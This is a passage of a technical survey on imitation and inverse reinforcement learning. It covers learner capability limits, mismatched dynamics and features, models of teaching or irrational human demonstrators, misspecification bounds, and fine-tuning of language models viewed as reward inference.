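They therefore add an assumption about the learner's options. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ over policy $\pi$ in state $s$, under reward $r$. The policy completeness error is

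$$\max_{\pi,\,r}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s}\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(s)}A_r^\pi(s,a)\Big],$$

averaged over the states the teacher visits. The first term is the largest improvement that any actions could bring, and the second is the largest improvement available to the learner. If the error stays below a constant as the task gets longer, their method avoids the quadratic growth in errors. The learner doesn't need the teacher's actions, as long as it has others that are nearly as good.

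Whether a slow stack is nearly as good depends on the rewards under consideration. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the teacher over a set of rewards $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi).$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward between 0 and 1, the block robot's worst shortfall equals the total variation distance, so robots with failure rates from 5% to 100% again have the same worst shortfall. Every robot that fails at most 5% of the time has a worst shortfall of zero if $\mathcal{R}$ contains only rewards that depend on whether the blocks are stacked and never favour a collapse. The engineer's choice of rewards therefore matters more than how well the robot matches its teacher.

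Where the learner practises also matters. Earlier methods saved time by starting practice runs from states in the teacher's recordings, but a learner that can't match its teacher may never reach those states on its own. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Another robot might get a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that practice should cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. They suggest finding these states in less expert data, such as recordings of a robot playing or performing the task imperfectly.

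In one experiment, a simulated ant had to cross a maze with an obstruction. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that starting practice from states in the less-expert data worked better than starting from the teacher's states.

### When it helps to ask the teacher

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can prevent errors from compounding when the learner can match the teacher. This had seemed to be DAgger's advantage over cloning. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds a different benefit of interaction. A learner that can act in the environment and ask what the teacher would do there may not need to represent the teacher's policy, because representing the teacher's action values $Q^{\pi_E}$ is enough.

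The values can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose the courier alternates between two equally good roads in a complicated pattern. A learner that copies her has to represent the pattern, even though the two roads have the same value.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns one time step at a time. The learner follows the policy it has learned for the earlier steps, and the teacher gives an action for each state it reaches. OVI then looks for the value function that gives the teacher's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, makes the learner more likely to take actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. The final policy for the step is the average of the policies from all rounds.

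The researchers compare what a learner can do efficiently in tasks with more than one step, depending on what it can represent.

| What the learner can represent | From recordings alone | By acting and asking the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | No | No |
| The teacher's action values | No | Yes |
| The teacher's policy | Yes | Yes |

Knowing the reward is not enough because it shows which states are good but not which actions lead there. A learner with recordings also needs more than the possible action values, because it can drift into states where it has no information about the teacher's choice. The researchers prove this even for tasks with two steps and only two candidate value functions. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of states.

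They tested learners of different sizes in four standard control tasks. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Cloning had 10 recorded runs, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the teacher labelled the learner's own runs. Averaged over 50 repetitions, cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer.

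In another test, on an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI approached the teacher's return faster than DAgger. OVI's regret fell even though the distance between its runs and the teacher's stayed constant, whereas DAgger's runs gradually became more like the teacher's.

Under the guarantee for the basic algorithm, halving the permitted loss requires 16 times as many questions to the teacher. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can take every action the teacher can. OVI therefore suits a learner with a small network and a capable body better than it suits Christiano's robot, which cannot move as fast as its teacher and would not benefit from being told to speed up.

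### A teacher in a different environment

A learner may have the same actions as its teacher but find that they have different effects. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum-entropy learner that matches how often the teacher visits each state. The teacher's transitions are $\tau_E$ and the learner's are $\tau_L$. They measure the difference by its largest value over all states and actions,

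$$d(\tau_L,\tau_E) = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}|\tau_L(s' \mid s,a) - \tau_E(s' \mid s,a)|,$$

and compare the learner with one whose teacher acted in the learner's own environment. The difference in return between the two is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d(\tau_L,\tau_E),$$

where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The example has three states, which we can picture as a hallway and two rooms that no one can leave. The good room gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad room gives -1. The teacher always heads for the good room, but her floor is slippery and 10% of the time she ends up in the bad one. The learner has a dry floor and could reach the good room every time. To match how often the teacher ends up in each room, the learner has to walk into the bad room on purpose 10% of the time.

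With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner's return is 7.2 instead of 9. The distance between the transitions is 0.2, so the general bound allows a loss of up to 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. The researchers cite this example as evidence that their bound is tight, but the example only shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the distance between the transitions.

The loss here comes from matching the teacher's accidents as if she had intended them, not from the learner's reward. That reward ranks the good room above the bad one, so an agent that simply maximised it would always go to the good room.

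Viano, Huang and colleagues address this by training the learner with an opponent that takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step and makes the worst possible move. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the opponent causes the 10% of visits to the bad room, so the learner can match the teacher while always heading for the good room, and its loss is zero.

The experiments compared the standard and robust methods in four grid worlds and an object world. The agent's moves were deterministic except for random noise, which could send it to any state with equal probability. The teacher's noise level was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and the learner's was 0, 0.05 or 0.1, giving 15 combinations. The standard method did worse the more the teacher's noise exceeded the learner's, while the robust method usually performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. When the teacher's noise was low,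 the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because its policy allowed for disturbances that did not occur.

The main comparison somewhat favors the robust method because it shows only the best result from four values of $\alpha$. An engineer would have to choose $\alpha$ from a rough estimate of the teacher's environment. Setting the opponent's share of control too low brings back much of the original loss, and setting it too high makes the learner overly cautious.

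### Features the learner cannot see

A learner's view of the task can also be incomplete. A human driver responds to what other people on the road are doing, while a car may have only cameras and distance sensors. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) models this with a matrix $A$. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1, but the learner sees only $A\phi(s)$. In the simplest case, $A$ deletes some of the features.

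Their measure of the danger is the teaching risk,

$$\rho(A; w) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v.$$

The vectors $v$ with $Av = 0$ are the changes in features that the learner can't see, and the teaching risk is the largest change in reward that such a change can produce. It lies between 0 and 1. If the learner's feature totals, as it sees them, are within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's, the difference in their true returns is less than

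$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w)\,D.$$

$D$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales a change that lies entirely in directions the learner can see. More demonstrations can reduce the first term but not the second.

The courier's weights are 10 for a delivery and -1 for a step. A learner that can't count steps has a teaching risk of about 0.10, while one that can't count deliveries has a risk of about 0.995. On the open map, the feature totals of the two roads differ by 2 steps, so $D = 2$. In the units of reward A, the learner that can't count steps can lose at most 2. It could lose exactly that much by taking the right road, since both roads end in one delivery. The bound for the learner that can't count deliveries is 20, but that learner loses nothing, because matching the courier's number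 of steps leads it to take the left road. A high teaching risk therefore means that a large loss is possible but not certain.

Haug and colleagues give an example in which the teaching risk is 1, the maximum. A row of five cells has rewards proportional to -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent starts in any of them with equal probability. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, where it earns an average of 0.75 per step. Going left and alternating between the first two cells produces the same visits to the middle cell, so the learner could earn an average of -0.75 per step while matching its teacher perfectly, as far as it can tell.

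A teacher who knew about this blind spot could limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If she alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its right, the learner's worst possible match earns -0.25 per step.

Missing features also affect what the learner infers about the teacher. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption about the set of possible feature totals, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every non-zero reward the learner can express. A method that assumes the teacher is optimal would therefore find no useful reward that fits her behavior.

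They tested the measure in grids of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each. For each number of visible features from 1 to 100, they generated five random matrices $A$ and trained a learner on an optimal teacher's feature totals. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many did well even at fairly high risk, so the researchers call their bound overly conservative. Learners with a high teaching risk did better when the discount factor was larger, probably because finding some distant reward was then good enough.

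The proposed remedy is to give the learner more features, which for a robot could mean installing a sensor. In each round, the algorithm adds the available feature that reduces the teaching risk most, and the learner trains again. In tests on 100 random grids with 70 features to choose from, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. Picking the feature that most improved the learner's performance worked slightly better, but it required simulating a full round of training for every candidate. Both methods need someone who knows the true reward weights and what the learner can't see.

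## People who demonstrate in order to teach, or who make mistakes

Haug and colleagues' teacher could protect a learner with a limited view of the world by demonstrating a worse policy than she was capable of. A learner that assumed this policy was her best would have inferred the wrong reward. Every method that infers a reward needs a model of the teacher's behaviour, and most assume that the teacher is optimal or soft-optimal. Neither assumption fits people exactly, because they make mistakes and may act differently when someone is learning from them.

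### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal. In the version closest to imitation learning, the robot watches the human act, then acts alone.

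In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, or one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, plans with the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

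Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while making two paperclips leads to $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$. One of each is therefore better when $\theta$ is below $51/92$ (about 0.554) and, by symmetry, above $41/92$ (about 0.446). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human follows this rule in the best pair of policies. Doing so raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3. Teaching helps only people who are nearly indifferent, because for everyone else the ordinary choice already leads the robot to the right action.

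The researchers also simulated a larger task. A human steered a robot around a grid for half the time, and the robot then started from a random position with a reward it had inferred by maximum entropy. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. An "instructive" human chose the run $\xi$ that maximised

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\xi) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\xi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the run's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the human cares about being understood. In the case they illustrate, an expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. The instructive run visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random rewards, instructive runs gave the robot a more accurate reward and lower regret.

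The robot's regret also depended on how much randomness it expected from the human, and was lowest at an intermediate level. Many different rewards predict the same run if the robot expects perfect behaviour, and it learns nothing from the run if it expects pure chance.

Games like this take a lot of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and no longer requires the human to be fully rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

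### What people do when they are teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They used simulated humans, but Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea on real people in *Showing versus Doing*.

Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the teacher follows a Boltzmann policy and uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward $R$ she is pursuing. A teacher who is showing the task, and not just doing it, chooses a run $\xi$ with probability

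$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \xi)^k}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \xi')^k},$$

where a larger $k$ means that she more strongly favours the runs that make her reward clear.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half of them earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route. Every route eventually revealed the goal by ending there, but some looked for a while as if they led to a different one. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many of three routes avoided this confusion. The average was 1.82 for people showing a partner their route and 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach the goal.

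With the third goal, people who were demonstrating changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. The model had not predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that the demonstrators zigzagged to signal that they were heading directly for the goal.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and white tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or cost 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it detoured over safe colours and often went back and forth between them. Those showing it returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group.

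The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles did not reduce the score. If each step had subtracted a point, the detours would have lowered the teacher's score, and a learner that cloned her policy would have copied them.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that had no model of teaching. It recovered the true reward more accurately from people who were showing. The researchers had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without this restriction, someone who repeatedly crosses orange tiles to show that the tiles are safe might appear to enjoy crossing them.

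### Whether to expect a lesson

A robot that knows people teach in this way could account for it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. They call a person literal if she just does the task, and pedagogic if she tries to teach a literal robot. A robot gets the same label as the kind of person it assumes she is.

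In one example, a person walks past a lawn and a robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot assigns a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot assigns zero.

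Suppose the robot then gains 3 by crossing the grass if crossing is allowed, loses 1 by crossing if it is forbidden, and gets 0 by staying off the grass. The literal robot always crosses, because crossing is worthwhile even if the probability that it is allowed is only 1/3. The pedagogic robot crosses only after seeing someone on the grass. If crossing is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, the average payoffs are as follows.

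| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations always rank this way, apart from ties, when the person and the robot share a payoff. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best robot for a pedagogic person, so swapping it for a literal one can't raise the payoff. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one. The literal robot is the best robot for a literal person, so swapping it for a pedagogic one can't raise the payoff either. The worst combination is therefore a literal person with a pedagogic robot, which mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

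They tested the ranking on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, where each robot had to guess which of the eight rewards was the true one. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot had done better.

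Part of the reason is that people differ. The literal model better fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better fit only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real people must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

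Giving the robot a more accurate model of its teachers did not improve its guesses about the reward. The model was a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, and it predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring rewards. Their example has two rewards and nine demonstrations, three of which fit both rewards. The more accurate model gives the true rewards behind those three a joint probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$, and the less accurate one gives them $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 instead of 2, which would reverse the result.) The example works because one reward is twice as common in the data as the other, while the robot assumes they are equally common. With the right assumption, the more accurate model would also have been better at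 inferring the rewards. The proof shows that such a reversal is possible, but doesn't explain why it happened with real people.

A teacher can also adapt to what a particular learner can do. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) studies learners that have their own preferences or constraints, such as a physical limitation, and weigh these against matching the teacher. Teachers who took them into account achieved significantly better results than teachers who ignored them, and the paper also covers the case in which the teacher doesn't know the constraints at first. Christiano's block-stacking robot would benefit from such a teacher. It knocked the blocks over instead of stacking them slowly because the human had never stacked slowly. If the human knew that the robot needed 10 seconds, she could take 10 seconds herself, and the robot could copy her successes as well as her failures.

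### Opposite rewards behind the same actions

The people discussed so far have been good at getting what they want, whether or not they wanted to teach. It is harder to infer their reward if we don't know how good they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a person's reward into her policy a planner. The planner includes all her skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

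Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. When the courier turns left at the junction, she may be planning perfectly with reward A, or she may have the exact opposite reward and always make the worst possible choice. She may also turn left whatever her reward is, or she may look only at the current step and have the copying reward, which gives 1 for each action she takes. These explanations have very different consequences for a robot that maximises the reward it infers.

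| Assumed planner | Inferred reward | Robot on the open map | Robot on the blocked map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Reward A | Left, regret 0 | Right, regret 0 |
| Always picks the worst plan | Minus reward A | Right, regret 2 | Left, regret 8 |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Either road | Either road |
| Looks one step ahead | Copying reward | Left, regret 0 | Left, regret 8 |

Watching the courier on more maps would not separate the first two rows, because a person who maximises $R$ and a person who minimises $-R$ act identically in every environment. Amin and Singh could eliminate the harmful ambiguity by choosing new environments, but their result was for an optimal teacher.

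Armstrong and Mindermann show that the possible loss is large by applying a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to a robot that knows only that the reward lies between -1 and 1 at each step. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the highest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

Simplicity does little to distinguish the true explanation of someone's behavior from some false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so adding a few symbols to the program for the simplest pair makes it a program for the policy. A few more symbols turn that into a program for a degenerate explanation, such as a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, or a reward of 1 for following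 the policy. These degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as the simplest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the true explanation and its reverse have nearly the same length.

They also argue that any explanation we would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and people even change their own minds about it.

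This last step is a conjecture, and one could reply that the shortest description of someone's behaviour may well describe her goals and habits of thought. Even then, the reasonable explanation would be as short as the degenerate ones but not noticeably shorter, so a preference for simplicity could not select it. The result depends on using a programming language in which the conversions are short, because in a contrived language any chosen explanation could be the shortest.

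### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The usual reply is that nobody infers rewards with so few assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often reach the same conclusions, which they could not do without sharing assumptions that they had not learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will suffice.

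Suppose we assume only that the courier does better by her own reward than someone who tosses a coin at the junction. Reward A passes this test, because turning left earns her 8 and the coin-tosser gets 7. Minus reward A fails, because she earns -8 and the coin-tosser -7. The zero reward also fails, because everyone earns the same. But the copying reward passes, since she collects 1 at the junction and the coin-tosser only 0.5 on average. To exclude it, we could also assume that her reward depends only on deliveries and steps, but the weights $(0, -1)$, which send a robot to the barrier when the left road closes, would still pass.

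The reply rules out the most extreme alternatives but leaves the ordinary ambiguity about rewards. Observing behaviour also can't confirm the reply's assumptions. If the courier were worse than chance at some task, as a gambler with a bad system might be, an observer who assumed otherwise would infer the wrong reward and find no sign of the error in the recordings.

Learning the biases from data has the same problem. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

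Another option is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor.

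This is evidence that her policy alone doesn't contain. But it helps only if we know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody has identified such parts in a human brain. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would be easier and would probably settle the question in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even this relies on assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

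### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

A behavioural model built on reasonable assumptions will still never be exactly right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared robots given the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that always assumed a Boltzmann policy. In random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption did far more harm than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she never considers a larger one further away. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann policy infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

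That person is far from the Boltzmann model. Hong and colleagues ask whether small errors in the model always lead to small errors in the inferred reward. They measure model error by the KL divergence from the person's action probabilities to the assumed ones, and reward error by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred ones $\tilde\theta$.

They first show that for any task with continuous actions, any recording and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Suppose a pilot can set a thruster anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model treats all settings as equally likely. A person who is 1,000 times as likely as the model predicts to choose settings within one particular millionth of the range differs from the model by only about 0.006 nats. But if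 the recorded setting falls in that millionth, the model understates its likelihood by a factor of 1,000. By applying such a change under some rewards and not others, an adversary can make the recording support almost any reward.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her habits would have to be odd at exactly the actions in the recording. Their second result excludes her by assuming that both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave. This means that, as the reward parameters change, the log-probability of any action always curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Averaged over possible recordings, the error then satisfies

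$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and $s$ ranges over the states the person visits.

The constant $c$ depends on how predictable the person is. Suppose she chooses between an option worth $\theta$ and one worth nothing, and her choices respond to only 90% of the difference, while the model assumes 100%. If $\theta = 1.5$, the model infers 1.35, a squared error of 0.0225. When $\theta$ can range from -2 to 2, $c$ is about 0.1 and the theorem allows a squared error of about 0.036, close to the actual 0.0225. When $\theta$ can range from -5 to 5, she is almost certain to choose the better option at either extreme, so $c$ falls to about 0.007 and the same divergence allows a squared error about 15 times as large.

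They also derive bounds for particular biases. If a person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound allows a divergence of up to 9.1 nats. A model that gives a probability of only 1% to something the person always does has a divergence of 4.6 nats, so the bound describes how the error grows but gives little indication of its size.

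The experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the reward shrank along with the divergence in all three grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander. In the grid worlds, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal with an unknown, larger reward. Its moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the simulated people either underestimated this randomness or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the effect of the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

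In the test with real people, ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, and the researchers cloned a single policy from their combined recordings. The volunteers tended to compensate too little for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards this cloned policy, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

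These results are good evidence that a better model usually helps, but the tests were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown number, and the models in the human test all lay between a near-optimal pilot and the correct answer. An engineer who thought the volunteers were short-sighted, when they misjudged gravity, might have a model that was wrong in some other direction. In Milli and Dragan's tile experiment, a more accurate model of people did not improve the robot's guesses. That result is also compatible with the theorem, which puts an upper limit on the error, because the limit can fall without the error falling.

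### Why the guarantees disagree

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that perfectly explains the teacher's policy under the assumed model. They ask which teachers the model can be wrong about without causing a harmful error in the inferred reward. By one standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does. A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

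| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong amount of randomness | Any, if the teacher sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong amount of randomness | Some, but with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the most tolerant of the three, but it still does not cover the problem cases above. The short-sighted person's most likely action is not the best one. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ who makes one paperclip and one staple in order to teach also does not choose the best action.

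Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to any error in the transitions, or to any error in the discount factor unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Hong and colleagues found that a small error in either should do little harm. A small example shows how both results can be right.

Suppose a person can have a reward of 9.05 now or 10 on the next step, and her discount factor is 0.9. The later reward is worth 9.00 to her, so she takes the immediate one slightly more often. A robot knows that the immediate reward is 9.05 but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. To explain her choices, it has to set the later reward at 10.11. If someone then corrects the robot's discount factor to 0.9, it values the later reward at 9.10 and decides to wait.

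This error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, about 0.11 on a reward of 10, but the inference fails Skalse and Abate's standard because the inferred reward has a different optimal policy. The regret is only 0.05, but the inferred reward ranks the two options in reverse, so a distance between rewards that ignores scale and shaping would be as large as possible. Measuring distance instead of requiring exact equivalence therefore doesn't necessarily make the conclusion more optimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, still find that a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the reward.

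The two groups also want different guarantees. Skalse and Abate require one that holds for every possible reward, so a single case like this one refutes it. Hong and colleagues average over recordings, assume that the right model would identify the reward, and exclude policies that respond erratically to it. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the learner can rule out most rewards in advance, as Hong and colleagues did by leaving only one number unknown.

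If the robot plans with the same wrong discount factor of 0.89, it values the later reward at 9.00 again and takes the immediate one, as the person usually does. The errors in its discount factor and its inferred reward cancel, so it imitates her correctly. They stop cancelling when the timing changes. With an assumed discount factor of 0.5, the robot would have inferred a later reward of 18. If both options were then available immediately, it would turn down 17 to get something worth 10.

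## Language models trained on demonstrated answers

A demonstration can also be a written answer. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect prompts with good answers and train a language model to reproduce the answers. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is therefore the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just adds that token to the text. Training minimises

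$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over the recorded answers, which is likelihood-based behavioural cloning. The teacher may be a person or another language model, and the intended reward is whatever makes an answer good, such as solving the problem correctly. This reward does not appear in the loss, but two groups of researchers argued in 2025 that the fine-tuned model contains a reward all the same.

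### Reading a reward from token probabilities

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, compare fine-tuning with inverse soft Q-learning, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues that searches for action values and then works out the reward from them. Without discounting and without a penalty on the rewards, that method maximises, for each recorded answer of $H$ tokens,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

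Each term in the sum is the reward that the action values imply for one token. The log-probability of a token is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, so we can add and subtract $V(s_t)$ in each term. The values then cancel, because an answer that has ended has nothing left to earn, and only $\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ remains. Maximising this is the same as minimising the fine-tuning loss. (The same cancellation makes cloning equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in any task without chance.)

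Despite the equivalence, fine-tuning does not single out one reward, because potential shaping leaves any soft-optimal policy unchanged. We can add $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ to each token's log-probability, for any function $V$ of the text so far that is zero once the answer has ended, and the resulting rewards fit the model equally well. Over a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, these rewards add up to $\log\pi(y \mid x) + V(s_0)$. If the teacher is soft-optimal with $\alpha = 1$, the recordings thus determine the difference in total reward between two complete answers to the same prompt, but not how that reward is distributed across tokens.

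Suppose the courier asks a model which road is shorter, and the model outputs "Turn left" or "Turn right". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | Probability halfway through fine-tuning | Probability at the end | Log-probability at the end | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn" | 0.50 | 0.60 | -0.51 | 0.18 |
| "left" | 0.50 | 0.80 | -0.22 | 0.47 |
| "right" | 0.40 | 0.15 | -1.90 | -0.98 |
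| End of answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | -0.51 | 0.18 |

The log-probabilities add up to -1.24 for "Turn left" and -2.92 for "Turn right", so the first answer's total is about 1.7 higher. If we use the log-probabilities as rewards, the whole difference falls on the second word. But a reward that is zero until the answer ends, and then 1.7 higher for "Turn left", fits the same model exactly. Li and colleagues call the learned reward dense in their abstract, meaning that every token has its own reward. The demonstrations fit any division of the total among the tokens, so the division is the researchers' choice.

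Log-probabilities also make a poor reward for further training. They are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. Suppose a good explanation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 times. The explanation's total reward is -10.5 and the empty answer's is -6.9, so an agent that maximises this reward would choose the empty answer.

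Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

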